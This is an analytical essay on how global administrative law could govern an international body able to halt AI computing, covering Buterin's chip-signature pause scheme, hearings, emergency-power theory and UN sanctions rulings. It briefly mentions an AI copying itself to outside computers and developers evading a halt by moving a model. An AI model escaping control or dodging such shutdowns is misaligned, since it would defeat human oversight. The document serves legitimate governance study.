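# Global administrative law and international bodies with the power to halt AI computing

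## What a compute halt is and what global administrative law asks of it

Global administrative law is the set of principles and mechanisms that hold bodies that administer across borders to standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decision, legality and review. Legal scholars named the field in the early 2000s. By then, organisations such as the United Nations Security Council and the World Bank were making decisions that directly affected people and firms, but few such organisations followed the procedures required of a national agency.

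Some newer proposals would give an international institution the much stronger power to stop large-scale artificial intelligence (AI) computing in an emergency. No such halt body exists as of December 2026. If states created one, it might have to act within hours, and its order would apply to firms and governments in many countries at once. Most of the evidence on whether it could still give them notice, reasons and a hearing comes from institutions unrelated to AI.

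### How a halt would work

AI models are software, so anyone with a copy can quickly make another, but the hardware they run on is much harder to copy. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and serving it to the public takes more. People in the field call this processing power compute. A handful of companies design the best chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. The chips' owners house them in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Data centres that large are hard to hide, and they stop running if their power is cut.

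In his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed a way to use this dependence to pause AI computing. The title refers to a programme of speeding up defensive technologies without concentrating power. Buterin's first choice for regulating AI is legal liability for the damage it does. He would support the pause if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

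The goal is to be able to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical period, to give humanity time to prepare. Buterin thinks a cut that large could easily decide whether people win or lose a fast struggle against a runaway AI, because the quality of AI has depended heavily on compute through several generations of the technology.

Governments could gain some ability to halt AI computing by registering AI hardware and verifying its location. Buterin also describes a more advanced method, in which manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware but not into consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received three digital signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can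 produce and that anyone can check.

The signed message does not identify any device, so a signature that works in one data centre works in every other, and the three bodies cannot use it to exempt a single device. They could still pass their signatures privately to a favoured operator. Buterin's optional remedy is for the hardware to also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures have appeared on a public blockchain. Such a cryptographic proof discloses nothing beyond the truth of the statement. His main worry here is militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI. He expects any government's safety rules to exempt its own military. He argues that legal shutdown orders could gradually come to include such exemptions, and that an all-or-nothing signature would make them difficult.

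Buterin also argues that the power to pause would do developers little harm until someone used it. He adds that the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops, and that a target below 100 percent makes it unnecessary to coerce small countries. He prefers limits that bind everybody equally over Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win a decisive lead and then force a limit on China. He admits that the pause is a stopgap, since he estimates that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

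The essay does not mention some consequences of its design. Computing would continue only while all three bodies agreed, so any one of them could stop the world's AI data centres by doing nothing, and a restart would need all three. This is the reverse of an expiry clause, which ends an emergency measure on a fixed date unless someone decides to renew it. The halt would also be slower than the phrase "pause button" suggests, because hardware that had just received its signatures could run for up to another week. The scheme would reach only machines built after it began. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year and every new machine carried the chip, older machines would still make up an eighth of the total after three years, so the halt could not achieve even a 90 percent cut.

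*Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2026) reported in March that Buterin had answered the US senator's call to stop AI data centres by again recommending a 90 to 99 percent reduction. In November he published *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), which criticises the idea that safety-minded companies should build the most dangerous AI first and make it safe afterwards. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the essay also suggests splitting a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, between jurisdictions so that no single organisation holds them all. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the essay proposes cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. Neither EconoTimes summary reports a change to the weekly signatures, and the January 2025 version remains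 the one to work from.

Whether anyone should pause AI is a separate, unresolved question. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown.

### Targeted and general halts

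Buterin's signature scheme allows only a general halt, which applies to all computing of a given kind, whoever owns it. A targeted halt applies only to a particular firm, site, model or training run.

How narrowly a halt can be targeted depends on what inspectors can see. To stop one training run without stopping the rest of a data centre, a halt body would have to tell training apart from other uses of the same chips. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims expertise, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking this are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. If that is right, a halt body could at present close named sites or all sites, but could do little in between.

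Closing a whole site stops a lot of other work along with the dangerous work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give a hypothetical breakdown of one AI company's compute. Research on new capabilities takes 64 percent, serving customers 19 percent, safeguards 4 percent and other research 4 percent, while 7 percent sits idle. Closing this company's data centres to halt capabilities research would also stop it from serving customers and running safeguards. Larsen and Dean propose moving compute instead of stopping it, so that capabilities research falls to 19 percent and serving customers rises to 51 percent. This milder measure depends on an independent auditor who can verify how the company uses its chips.

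The table lists who each kind of halt would affect. No international body has ordered a halt, so the entries are inferences from how the industry works.

| Affected party | Targeted halt | General halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owners | The owner of the named site loses the use of its hardware and any rent from it; competitors keep theirs | Every owner of covered hardware loses its use |
| AI developers | The named developer stops while rivals catch up or pull ahead | All developers stop together |
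| Cloud customers, who rent compute or buy AI services | Customers of the site have to move their work, if other providers have room | Customers have almost nowhere to go |
| Host states | One government enforces the order and bears the lost investment and tax | Every government with large data centres does |
| States without an AI industry | Little changes, unless their banks or hospitals depend on the named provider | They lose services they buy from abroad |

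The two kinds of halt also call for different procedures. A firm that a halt body singles out can respond to the specific case against it, and might argue that the evidence concerns another company's model. A general halt affects millions of people who have no accusation to answer. They may still have views on how serious a danger should be before the body shuts off services they use, but giving those views is only useful before the emergency.

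### Global administrative law and the place of a halt body

The field took shape at New York University School of Law, where the Global Administrative Law Research Project collected examples of administrative law operating beyond the state. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) used the project's first results to define the field. The definition covers all the rules, procedures and shared expectations that make global bodies more accountable, or that otherwise bear on how accountable they are. The main ones require these bodies to be open, let people take part, give reasons and act lawfully, or allow someone to review what they decide.

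The idea had precursors. In the late nineteenth century, Lorenz von Stein wrote about international public health work as a kind of administration, and lawyers before the Second World War studied the international unions that ran posts and telecommunications. Most textbooks dropped the approach after 1945. Kingsbury and colleagues revived it because they thought international bodies were not accountable enough. The traditional defence is that these bodies answer to states, whose governments answer to voters and courts. The three scholars thought this was no longer credible, because some of the bodies were too independent to count as mere agents of states.

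"The Emergence of Global Administrative Law" defines administrative action as making rules, deciding individual cases and taking other decisions that are neither treaty-making nor simply settling disputes. A halt body's rules about when to order a halt would count as administrative action, as would each halt order, but the treaty that founded the body would not.

Kingsbury and colleagues distinguish five types of global administration, which often overlap:

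- formal international organisations, such as the Security Council with its sanctions committees;
- networks of national officials who cooperate without a binding procedure, such as the central bankers of the Basel Committee;
- national regulators who carry out an international regime at home, for example on greenhouse gases, an arrangement the three scholars call distributed administration;
- hybrid bodies that combine governments and private members, such as ICANN, which manages internet addresses;
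- private bodies with regulatory functions, such as the International Organization for Standardization.

A halt body that states set up by treaty would be a formal international organisation, but other types of administration might carry out its orders. If it told governments to close data centres, national regulators would close them, and much of the work would be distributed administration. Buterin specifies only "major international bodies", so his three signatories could be of more than one type. They would need no regulator to act for them, because hardware everywhere would stop if a required signature did not arrive.

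National and regional courts have often reviewed international decisions indirectly, through the local measures that implement them. Kingsbury and colleagues describe suits in Europe against the European Union regulations that gave effect to Security Council sanctions. Under a system of weekly signatures, a firm would have no such measure to challenge, apart from whatever law had made manufacturers install the chip years before. If it sued the signatories themselves, it would probably face the immunity that international organisations have in national courts.

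### What the four requirements would demand

Kingsbury (2020), in *Frontiers of Global Administrative Law in the 2020s*, groups together four principles: transparency, participation, reason-giving and review. One can work out what each would require of a compute halt from how it has been applied in other fields.

Transparency would oblige a halt body to publish its rules in advance, including the danger signs that justify a halt and the hardware it can reach. It would also have to publish each halt order, with as much of the evidence as it safely could. Without transparency, the other three requirements lose most of their value, because nobody can answer or appeal a case they have not seen. But transparency also conflicts with the halt body's task more than the other requirements do. Kingsbury concedes that in security matters it may defeat the purpose of regulation. A developer with early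 warning of a halt could copy a model to hardware that the order did not cover, and a full account of the model's actions might help someone else build another. The halt body would probably rely on some closed evidence, which it would withhold from the affected party.

Participation means consultation when a body makes general rules, but something different when it decides individual cases. The Basel Committee posted drafts of its capital rules for banks, invited comments and gave reasons for its revisions. A halt body could do the same with its danger signs when there is no emergency. Kingsbury and colleagues caution that global bodies had granted participation in rulemaking only in a limited number of cases.

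For an individual decision, participation means a hearing. In the *Shrimp/Turtle* case of 1998, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization faulted the United States for restricting shrimp imports without giving the exporting countries a "formal opportunity to be heard". The Financial Action Task Force, which polices money laundering, has let even non-member states comment before putting them on its list of uncooperative countries. Both cases concern a prior hearing, which is a chance to answer the case before a measure takes effect. A later hearing counts only if the people holding it have the power to change or end the measure. Trade restrictions and blacklists can wait some weeks for a reply, but a halt order against a system that is already doing damage may be unable to. Even so, the delay of up to seven days built into Buterin's signatures would leave time for a short prior hearing.

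To satisfy the duty to give reasons, a halt body would have to state in writing what danger it saw, which evidence persuaded it and why a narrower measure would not have been enough. It would also have to answer the main objections. The world anti-doping regime already requires a written, reasoned decision for measures against an athlete. The Security Council asks a government that proposes a name for its asset-freeze list to justify the proposal, at least internally. Each involves a decision that someone can explain. Under Buterin's scheme, however, a body could halt the world's AI computing by leaving a message unsigned, without issuing an order or any text. The founding treaty would therefore have to treat a refusal to sign as a decision and require the body to explain it every week for as long as the halt lasted.

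Review means that someone other than the decision-maker examines a decision and can correct it or recommend a correction. The World Bank's Inspection Panel hears complaints from people harmed by the bank's projects, but it can only report and recommend, so it cannot stop a project. The Court of Arbitration for Sport hears appeals against doping decisions. An organisation without any review also weakens its own legal position. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that German courts could treat the European Space Agency as immune from a suit by two workers, and a material factor was that the workers had other reasonable ways to protect their rights.

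A tribunal could review a targeted halt in a familiar way. If it found that the halt body had named the wrong site, it could let that site restart. Buterin's general halt allows no such remedy, because no one could switch one machine back on without switching on every other covered machine in the world. If a hospital group proved that its machines only read scans, the tribunal could end the halt for everyone, refuse relief or at most award compensation. This design prevents armies from buying exemptions, but it also prevents a tribunal from granting deserved ones. States that adopted the scheme would therefore have to decide the hard cases in advance, when they chose which hardware should carry the chip.

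### Legal duties and scholars' proposals

No single treaty imposes these four requirements on all global bodies, and Kingsbury and colleagues found each of the usual sources of international law insufficient. Treaties rarely deal with administrative procedure, and those that do usually bind states but not international institutions. Customary law grows mainly out of state practice. General principles of law cover little beyond organisations' internal business and norms on which legal systems worldwide already converge. Kingsbury and colleagues asked whether a body of law could grow from the practice of all the institutions concerned, public and private, but noted the difficulty of deciding whose practice should count.

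Some of the requirements are legally binding on particular states. Members of the World Trade Organization have to follow its rulings on fair procedure. Parties to the Aarhus Convention must give the public access to environmental information. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees access to a court, and the European Court of Human Rights expects member states to secure roughly equivalent protection when they hand powers to an international organisation. European states that joined a halt body could therefore have a duty regarding its procedures even if its founding treaty contained none. Elsewhere the requirements rest on an institution's own policy, as with the Inspection Panel, or on scholars' opinion that the institution should have such a policy.

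Kingsbury calls the original project "explicitly a normative intervention". He describes its norms as the product of many separate decisions by courts, regulators, firms and campaigners, made without an overall plan and with very uneven results. The procedures take money and time, and for bodies that only align technical standards they can do more harm than good. He sees a far greater need for them when a programme may impose serious deprivations on individuals or groups. A halt would impose such deprivations on a great many people, which is a strong argument for building the requirements into any treaty that creates a halt body.

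He also reports a criticism that applies with some force to the last row of the table. People connected with developing countries have long said that the promise of participation is illusory, because civil society groups there lack the organisation and money to take part and business interests outmatch them. A consultation on halt rules would probably draw long submissions from chip companies and AI developers. A government with no AI industry and only two officials who follow the subject would struggle to reply, even though its hospitals and banks might depend on the outcome. Paying for such states to take part would help more than just inviting everyone to comment.

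National legal systems commonly relax their administrative law standards for national security and for central banks. Kingsbury and colleagues left open how far global bodies should copy those exceptions. A body with the power to halt AI computing would have an obvious claim to the security exception. Theorists disagree about whether procedural principles can bind emergency power at all.

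## The theoretical dispute over binding emergency power by procedure

Part of the dispute is whether fair procedure makes global bodies accountable even in ordinary times. If it does not, it is unlikely to do so in an emergency.

### Whether procedure makes global power accountable

Esty (2006), in *Good Governance at the Supranational Scale*, is optimistic that administrative law can make global bodies more acceptable, as it did for the new American federal agencies of the 1930s. He compares distrust of global institutions with the suspicion those agencies faced, when people also complained that distant, unelected officials were making important choices. He lists six reasons why people accept authority: elections, expertise, the stability that law brings, checks and balances, open deliberation, and the design of the decision-making process. Global bodies have little claim to authority from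 elections, so he relies most on the design of the process. His tools include conflict-of-interest rules, published drafts, documented decisions, hearings and review.

Esty concedes that procedure cannot fully make up for the lack of elections. Administrative law had advanced furthest in the more formal organisations he studied, but he leaves open whether it gave them authority or they adopted it to protect authority they already had. A halt body would be in a harder position than the organisations he studied, because states would have to give it drastic powers before it had any record of fairness.

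Richard Stewart, one of the scholars who defined global administrative law, is more worried about whose interests get ignored. His *Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (2014) argues that specialised global regulators systematically give more weight to powerful states and well-organized businesses than to weaker groups. He attributes this to how the regulators are built, so it can happen without bad intentions. One of his examples is the Security Council's sanctions on Al-Barakaat, a money-transfer company that was Somalia's largest employer. The sanctions cut tens of thousands of Somalis off from money they relied on from relatives abroad. Halting a data centre could harm its customers in the same way.

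B. S. Chimni, an Indian scholar of international law, doubts that procedure addresses the cause of this bias. He argued in 2004 that the growing network of international institutions serves Western states and a transnational capitalist class. In a 2005 article, he described global administrative law as having two faces, co-option and resistance. Procedure that looks fair can make the rule of the strong easier to accept, though weaker groups can sometimes use it against the strong. That same year, Susan Marks examined the effect of the field's name. Calling a decision "administrative" suggests that it is technical work for experts, even when it is a political choice about who should bear a loss.

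Some evidence supports the sceptics. Kingsbury reports that drug companies, seeking stronger protection for their products and tighter constraints on governments, successfully pushed for extensive procedural rights in the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property and again in the Trans-Pacific Partnership. European campaign groups that once favoured participation rights came to see some of these rights as a licence for business to lobby.

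But Chimni has not rejected global administrative law. In a 2017 book he called it only a partial approach but included adherence to it among the aims of his programme for reforming international institutions. Trevor Manuel, then South Africa's finance minister, told a conference in 2008 that global administrative law was an idea whose time had come. He had represented his country in several of the bodies concerned and thought their decision-making was poor. Kingsbury thinks the procedures can be window-dressing or a useful tool for the powerless, depending on the struggles in each case.

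The sceptics' point is strong for a halt body. The right to contest a targeted halt would belong mostly to some of the richest companies in the world, the owners of large data centres. A few governments with influence over the body's experts might also use a halt against a rival's industry, and a hearing with careful written reasons would make the order look neutral. Still, the written reasons would let outsiders compare how the body treats firms from different countries, and bias would be much harder to prove without them.

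Nico Krisch, another of the field's founders, raised a separate problem in a 2006 article. An accountable global body must answer to somebody, and there is no agreement on who that is. National publics, the community of states and the world's people all have a claim, and they may want different things. The objection matters less for a targeted halt, since the firm that has lost its computing is plainly entitled to an answer. It matters a great deal for a general halt, because voters in a country with many data centres might oppose one that most governments supported, and no hearing procedure can determine whose view should prevail.

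### Whether law can bind an emergency power

The more fundamental doubt goes back to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who argued in the 1920s that law cannot govern an emergency. He reasoned that nobody can list in advance what an emergency will look like or what ending it will require, so somebody must be free to decide both. In his theory, that person is the true sovereign. Schmitt later served the Nazi regime. *Schmitten in the USA* (Dyzenhaus, 2020) traces how he continues to appeal to some American lawyers.

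The most prominent of these lawyers is Adrian Vermeule of Harvard Law School. In *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, Vermeule (2009) claims that American administrative law is full of "black holes", where the law exempts the government from legal limits altogether, and "grey holes", where some limits remain but are too weak to restrain it. Criddle (2010), in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, explains that Vermeule finds the black holes in the federal Administrative Procedure Act's many exceptions to its own requirements. He finds the grey holes where judges apply flexible standards such as "reasonableness" and "good cause" so generously in a crisis that the government always passes.

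Vermeule thinks legislators cannot avoid writing vague standards and exceptions for emergencies. They cannot foresee every emergency, they have to write one code for many very different agencies, and they are afraid of restricting the government when it most needs freedom to act. The same could easily happen in a treaty on AI computing. If an article required a prior hearing "except where urgency makes this impracticable", the halt body would claim urgency every time, and a tribunal with less technical knowledge would be reluctant to disagree.

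David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, is the main critic of this line of thought. He described grey holes in *The Constitution of Law*, before Vermeule's article appeared, and considers them worse than black holes. If a detainee has a few procedural rights but no real chance to contest the detention, the government can do as it likes and still claim to obey the law. Dyzenhaus writes that a little legality can be "more lethal to the rule of law than none".

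Dyzenhaus takes his examples from the courts. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1942), a wartime regulation let a British minister detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" was hostile. The House of Lords held that the minister's own word was enough. South Africa's highest court followed this reasoning in the 1960s, when it refused to order that Albie Sachs, an apartheid opponent held for interrogation, be given books and writing materials. Dyzenhaus later told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that such rulings had enabled the security forces to mistreat prisoners in secret.

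Dyzenhaus and Vermeule agree about much of the history. Dyzenhaus calls the record of judges in emergencies dismal at worst and ambiguous at best. In *Legality's Affirmation* (2017), he also praises Vermeule's later account of how the American administrative state grew out of the law's own logic. They differ over whether judges could do better. Lord Atkin dissented in *Liversidge*, and a few lower-court judges in South Africa read the security laws in the light of older common-law protections. Dyzenhaus takes these judges as proof that the law already gave courts the means to do better. Vermeule could reply that they were outvoted or overruled, as his theory predicts. On the evidence of these cases, Vermeule better predicts how judges will behave, but that is a poor reason to stop asking more of them.

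An international body would probably have more such gaps than a national agency, since no court has general power to review it. If its treaty let a tribunal hear appeals but allowed the body to rely entirely on closed evidence, the result would be a grey hole in Dyzenhaus's sense, because the firm would get a hearing but could not respond to evidence it had not seen.

Oren Gross, another legal scholar whom Dyzenhaus discusses, would leave emergency powers out of the law. Officials who thought it necessary would break the law openly, then ask the public to approve or punish what they had done. Gross hopes that uncertainty about the public's verdict would make them cautious. Dyzenhaus answers that officials would soon learn to expect forgiveness. Gross's proposal raises a further problem for AI computing, because if no institution could lawfully order a halt, the most likely substitute would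 be one state cutting off another's data centres by sabotage or force. A public inquiry afterwards would do little to remedy that.

### What happens when international bodies use emergency powers

J. Benton Heath's *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (2016) tests these theories on the World Health Organization. Heath starts from a tension in every expert body that manages crises. Such a body asks for obedience because of what it knows, but deciding whether an emergency exists means judging whether the situation justifies extraordinary power, which is not a scientific question, and written criteria always leave room for interpretation. Critics said the organization did too much about swine flu in 2009 and acted too late on Ebola in 2014. Heath thinks they exploited the same weakness in both cases, because the organization could not fully justify either decision on scientific or political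 grounds.

A halt body would face an acute form of this problem. Its engineers might estimate the chance that a model will copy itself onto outside computers, but their training would not have taught them how high that chance must be to justify shutting down the software that hospitals use.

Heath also replies to Vermeule. He accepts that broad grants of power and vague standards do little in a crisis, but points out that law also contains procedural rules, which set who decides, whom they must consult and what they must disclose. Officials may break these rules, but everyone can see when they do. This answers the problem of grey holes well, but it is a weaker answer to black holes, since many of those are exceptions to procedural rules. The safest rules for a halt body are therefore those that need no exception for urgency. A duty to consult before acting will eventually be given such an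 exception, but a duty to publish reasons within three days of acting can do without one because the danger is already under control by then.

He is also sceptical of what aid workers call the "myth of speed". An emergency involves a long series of decisions, most of which are not rushed. The SARS outbreak of 2003 took months to contain, and the international emergency over Ebola, declared in August 2014, was still in force in October 2015. The same would be true of a compute halt. Buterin imagines a pause of one to two years, and only in the first hours would there be no time for argument.

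"Forced dissent" would be the easiest of Heath's three design principles for a halt body to adopt. Expert committees tend to agree with whoever convened them, so Heath would have each member write down a recommendation, with reasons, before the meeting, and perhaps also what evidence would change the member's mind. "Epistemic openness" would add people who understand the consequences of a decision, such as economists and human rights specialists. "Managed decentralization" means leaving a crisis to national authorities, with help from international networks, until they can no longer cope. That suits epidemics better than AI, because the government best placed to stop a dangerous model might be the one building it.

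*International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019), by the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, describes international organisations stretching the limits of their competence in emergencies. His book of the same year tries to explain why they keep some of the new powers after the crisis, which he calls a ratchet, and lose others, which he calls a rollback. He summarises the book in *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations.

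After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council imposed permanent legal duties on every state and put terrorism suspects on sanctions lists with no means of appeal, both on a scale it had not attempted before. It kept the power to impose such duties and used it again in 2004, when supporters dismissed objections based on the UN Charter as "legal niceties". But after years of pressure from states, campaigners and courts, it had to accept limits on the sanctions lists. The United States and most of the other permanent members had wanted to keep both powers, so their influence cannot explain why only one was limited.

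Kreuder-Sonnen explains this as a contest between supporters and opponents to persuade an audience that the power is or is not proportionate. Supporters do better when people still feel the danger and the measure seems to work, and opponents when the measure violates rights that almost everyone accepts. The duties to legislate intruded only on states, while the blacklists punished named individuals without a hearing.

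If he is right, a halt body's powers would probably grow. Fear of AI could last for years, and few people are likely to sympathise with a technology company as they do with a person locked out of his own bank account. A general halt might provoke more resistance because it would affect many people. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen warn in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health* that each use of emergency powers makes the next one easier, and they look for institutional ways to contain these powers. Kreuder-Sonnen notes that international organisations have no real emergency constitutions, so their actions in a crisis tend to be informal and secretive.

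Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, designed such a constitution for national governments in 2004, and Dyzenhaus gives a critical account of it. The legislature must approve a state of emergency very quickly and renew it at short intervals. Each renewal requires a larger majority than the last, so a smaller and smaller minority can end the emergency. Ackerman would also give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that see secret intelligence. He expects little of judges during the emergency.

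Suppose a halt body had 50 member states, and successive renewals needed the votes of 60, 70 and then 80 percent of them. Twenty-one states could end the halt at the first renewal, 16 at the second and 11 at the third. Applying this rule requires counting votes rather than having a court judge the danger, which leaves less room for the kind of deference Vermeule describes. But Dyzenhaus points out that Ackerman relies on courts to speak up if the government ignores the voting rules altogether, despite arguing that courts cannot be relied on in emergencies.

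### Weighing delay against error

None of these theories includes a rule for when a body should hold its hearing before it acts and when it can wait until afterwards. American law has a test for this, set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file and offered an oral hearing only later. Eldridge argued that the constitutional right to due process entitled him to one first.

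The Supreme Court said that whether Eldridge should get a hearing before his benefits stopped depended on three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure would produce a mistake, together with the probable value of any extra safeguard; and the government's interest, including the cost and burden of extra procedure. A court must weigh the first two against the third. The Court ruled against Eldridge, who had been able to respond in writing before the benefits stopped and would receive the missed payments if he won at the later hearing. It did so even though a final decision typically took more than a year.

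A simple model can adapt the test to a halt. It is only an illustration: neither the Court nor any of the scholars above proposed it, and all its numbers are invented. A prior hearing is worth its delay only if

(1 − q) × r × C × T > q × h × H

where

- q is the chance that the danger is real;
- r is the share of wrongful halts that a prior hearing would prevent;
- C is the cost of the halt per day;
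- T is the number of days a wrongful halt lasts before a later hearing corrects it;
- h is the chance that the harm becomes irreversible while the prior hearing is going on;
- H is the size of that harm.

The left side is the expected saving from a prior hearing. With probability 1 − q the danger is not real, and a halt without a hearing then wastes C dollars a day for T days. A hearing would have prevented a share r of these mistaken halts. The right side is the expected loss from waiting, which occurs only if the danger is real and becomes irreversible during the delay.

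Suppose q is 0.1, r is 0.5, C is 1 billion dollars and h is 0.02. If a later hearing corrects mistakes in 14 days, the left side is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 billion × 14, or 6.3 billion dollars. The right side is 0.1 × 0.02 × H, or 0.002 × H. Acting first is therefore justified if the possible harm, H, is more than about 3.2 trillion dollars. The threshold rises to about 20 trillion if correction takes 90 days, and to about 82 trillion if it takes a year, roughly the delay that the Court tolerated in Eldridge's case.

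Acting before a hearing is easier to justify when a hearing follows quickly, because each week it takes to correct a mistake weakens the case for skipping the prior hearing. A body that wants the freedom to halt computing within hours should therefore also want a fast tribunal. The justification depends on how long corrections actually take, since a treaty could require a decision within 14 days and the tribunal could still take 90.

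The threshold also depends heavily on the evidence, as the next table shows. Each figure is the harm, in trillions of dollars, above which acting first is justified.

| Chance that the danger is real | Mistakes corrected in 14 days | Mistakes corrected in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 35 | 223 |
| 10 percent | 3.2 | 20 |
| 50 percent | 0.35 | 2.3 |

A body could also hold a shorter hearing before ordering a halt. Suppose a week-long hearing carries the 2 percent risk, and the risk grows evenly with time. A one-day hearing would then carry a risk of about 0.3 percent. Even if it prevented only 10 percent of wrongful halts instead of 50, the harm would have to exceed 4.4 trillion dollars to justify skipping it, assuming a 14-day correction time. For harms between 3.2 and 4.4 trillion dollars, a week-long hearing would be too slow, but a one-day hearing would still be worth holding.

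The model omits the risks that a prior hearing would warn the people running a dangerous system or persuade the body to drop a halt that was needed. Both risks favour acting first. Measuring C in dollars also repeats the disregard Stewart complains of, because a poor country's hospitals add almost nothing to the total. Dyzenhaus would distrust the whole method. Under the main Supreme Court opinion in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), which was based on the *Mathews* balance, a military tribunal could be enough of a hearing for an American citizen held as an enemy combatant. Dyzenhaus objects that this lets the government set up procedures in which a detainee has no real opportunity to contest the case.

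### When the possible harm is extinction

People who want the power to halt AI computing often fear that AI could kill everyone. If H is infinite, the right side of the formula is infinite for any chance above zero, so a prior hearing is never worth its delay and the formula places no limit on the power.

The problem remains even if the potential loss is finite. American regulators value a statistical life at roughly 10 million dollars. For 8 billion people that comes to 80,000 trillion dollars, without counting future generations. With the other numbers as before and a correction time of 14 days, the body could act first whenever the chance of a real danger exceeded about 1 in 230,000. If it ordered a halt every time the chance was at that level, it would order about 230,000 wrongful halts for each justified one.

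One response is that halts might carry extreme risks too. A state that saw its data centres shut down might suspect an attack and start a war. But if halting and not halting both carry a small chance of catastrophe, the result depends on which probability is larger, and nobody knows that. This is a reason to distrust the formula in such cases, but it gives the body no guidance on what to do.

A better reply is that the formula compares a hearing before the halt with a later one, and the argument from extinction concerns only the harm that might occur during the earlier hearing. That risk is largely gone once the computers are off. The risk of extinction can therefore justify acting before a hearing, but however large H is, it gives the body no reason to refuse one during the halt.

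The later hearing still has to decide whether the halt should continue, and the same argument applies. If any chance of extinction is enough to continue the halt, it will never end, so the limits have to come from rules that do not depend on the size of H.

A minimum standard of evidence would be one such rule. The treaty could forbid a halt unless the chance of a real danger was at least, for example, 10 percent. If the estimates were sound, there would be at most nine wrongful halts for each justified one. Critics can object that the rule would forbid a halt even when the chance of extinction was 9 percent, which sounds reckless. Defenders can reply that the body's own estimates are unreliable, because officials who want to act can nearly always find a frightening number, and that a power any small probability can trigger is in practice unlimited. How persuasive this reply is depends on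 whether one is more afraid of a missed danger or of an institution that can halt computing whenever it likes.

Vermeule would expect judges to accept whatever figure the body gave them. Heath's forced dissent suggests a way to make that harder. Each adviser could write down an estimate before the meeting, and the treaty could require the median of those estimates to exceed the minimum. A tribunal could check whether this requirement was met without understanding the model. The director could then no longer supply the number alone, though the advisers might all be wrong.

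An expiry clause limits the damage from a wrongful halt but doesn't make one less likely. If every halt ended after 14 days, a wrongful one would cost at most 14 billion dollars in the example above, however great the feared harm. South African history shows how such a clause can fail. The law under which the police held Sachs allowed 90 days' detention on "any particular occasion" and lapsed after a year unless the State President renewed it. Two critics at the time called their article "The Permanence of the Temporary". Later security laws provided for indefinite detention.

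Someone other than the holder of an emergency power must therefore decide whether to renew it. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, whose 1948 book on constitutional dictatorship Dyzenhaus examines, made this one of his conditions for emergency rule. He argued that the people who hold the power should decide neither when it begins nor when it ends. His model was ancient Rome, where the Senate proposed a dictatorship and the dictator served for no more than six months. Yet Rossiter's favourite modern example was Abraham Lincoln, who took emergency powers on his own authority. Dyzenhaus thinks this exception shows that the condition does little to restrain a leader who is convinced that the danger is real.

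A halt body could let its director issue the first order and require its member states to approve every renewal by Ackerman's rising majorities. This would restrain the power even if everyone believed that H was enormous, because the halt would need more and more votes to continue. It would also be the riskiest of these rules. Ackerman designed it for terrorist attacks, after which the immediate danger usually fades. A dangerous AI model does not become safer while it is halted, and in the 50-member example 11 governments could block the third renewal and let it run again. If those governments owned most of the hardware, they would have a strong commercial reason to do so.

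For an expiry clause to be effective, engineers would also have to build the hardware to restart by default. Under Buterin's scheme, a restart needs all three signatures, so the clause would have to oblige the signatories to sign once a renewal vote had failed. A signatory who still believed that lives were at stake might refuse.

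## Court rulings on United Nations sanctions imposed without a hearing

In October 1999 the Security Council set up a committee to name people and organisations whose assets every state had to freeze. The list covered the Taliban at first, and the Council later extended it to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda and their associates. A government proposed a name, and if no other committee member objected, the freeze applied worldwide. The committee gave no warning, did not have to disclose its reasons or evidence afterwards, and allowed no appeal.

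Removal from the list depended on diplomacy. Until 2006, a listed person had to persuade the government of the country where he lived or held citizenship to take up his case. The committee decided by consensus, so any member, including the one that had proposed the name, could block a removal.

People on the sanctions lists could not sue the Security Council, but they could challenge the local laws that carried out its asset freezes. The resulting rulings are the fullest body of case law on sudden coercive measures by an international body, so they are the best available guide to how courts might treat an order to halt AI computing.

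### Kadi I: reasons and a hearing after the first freeze

The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on 17 October 2001 at the request of the United States. The European Union froze his assets three days later, and he sued in December. A foundation linked to the Somali money-transfer company Al-Barakaat brought a similar case.

A lower EU court dismissed both cases in 2005. It reasoned that the EU had no discretion over the freeze, so judges could check it only against *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law that no state may depart from. When Kadi appealed, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom argued that even this check went too far. The British government relied on the UN Charter, which gives its obligations priority over those under any other treaty.

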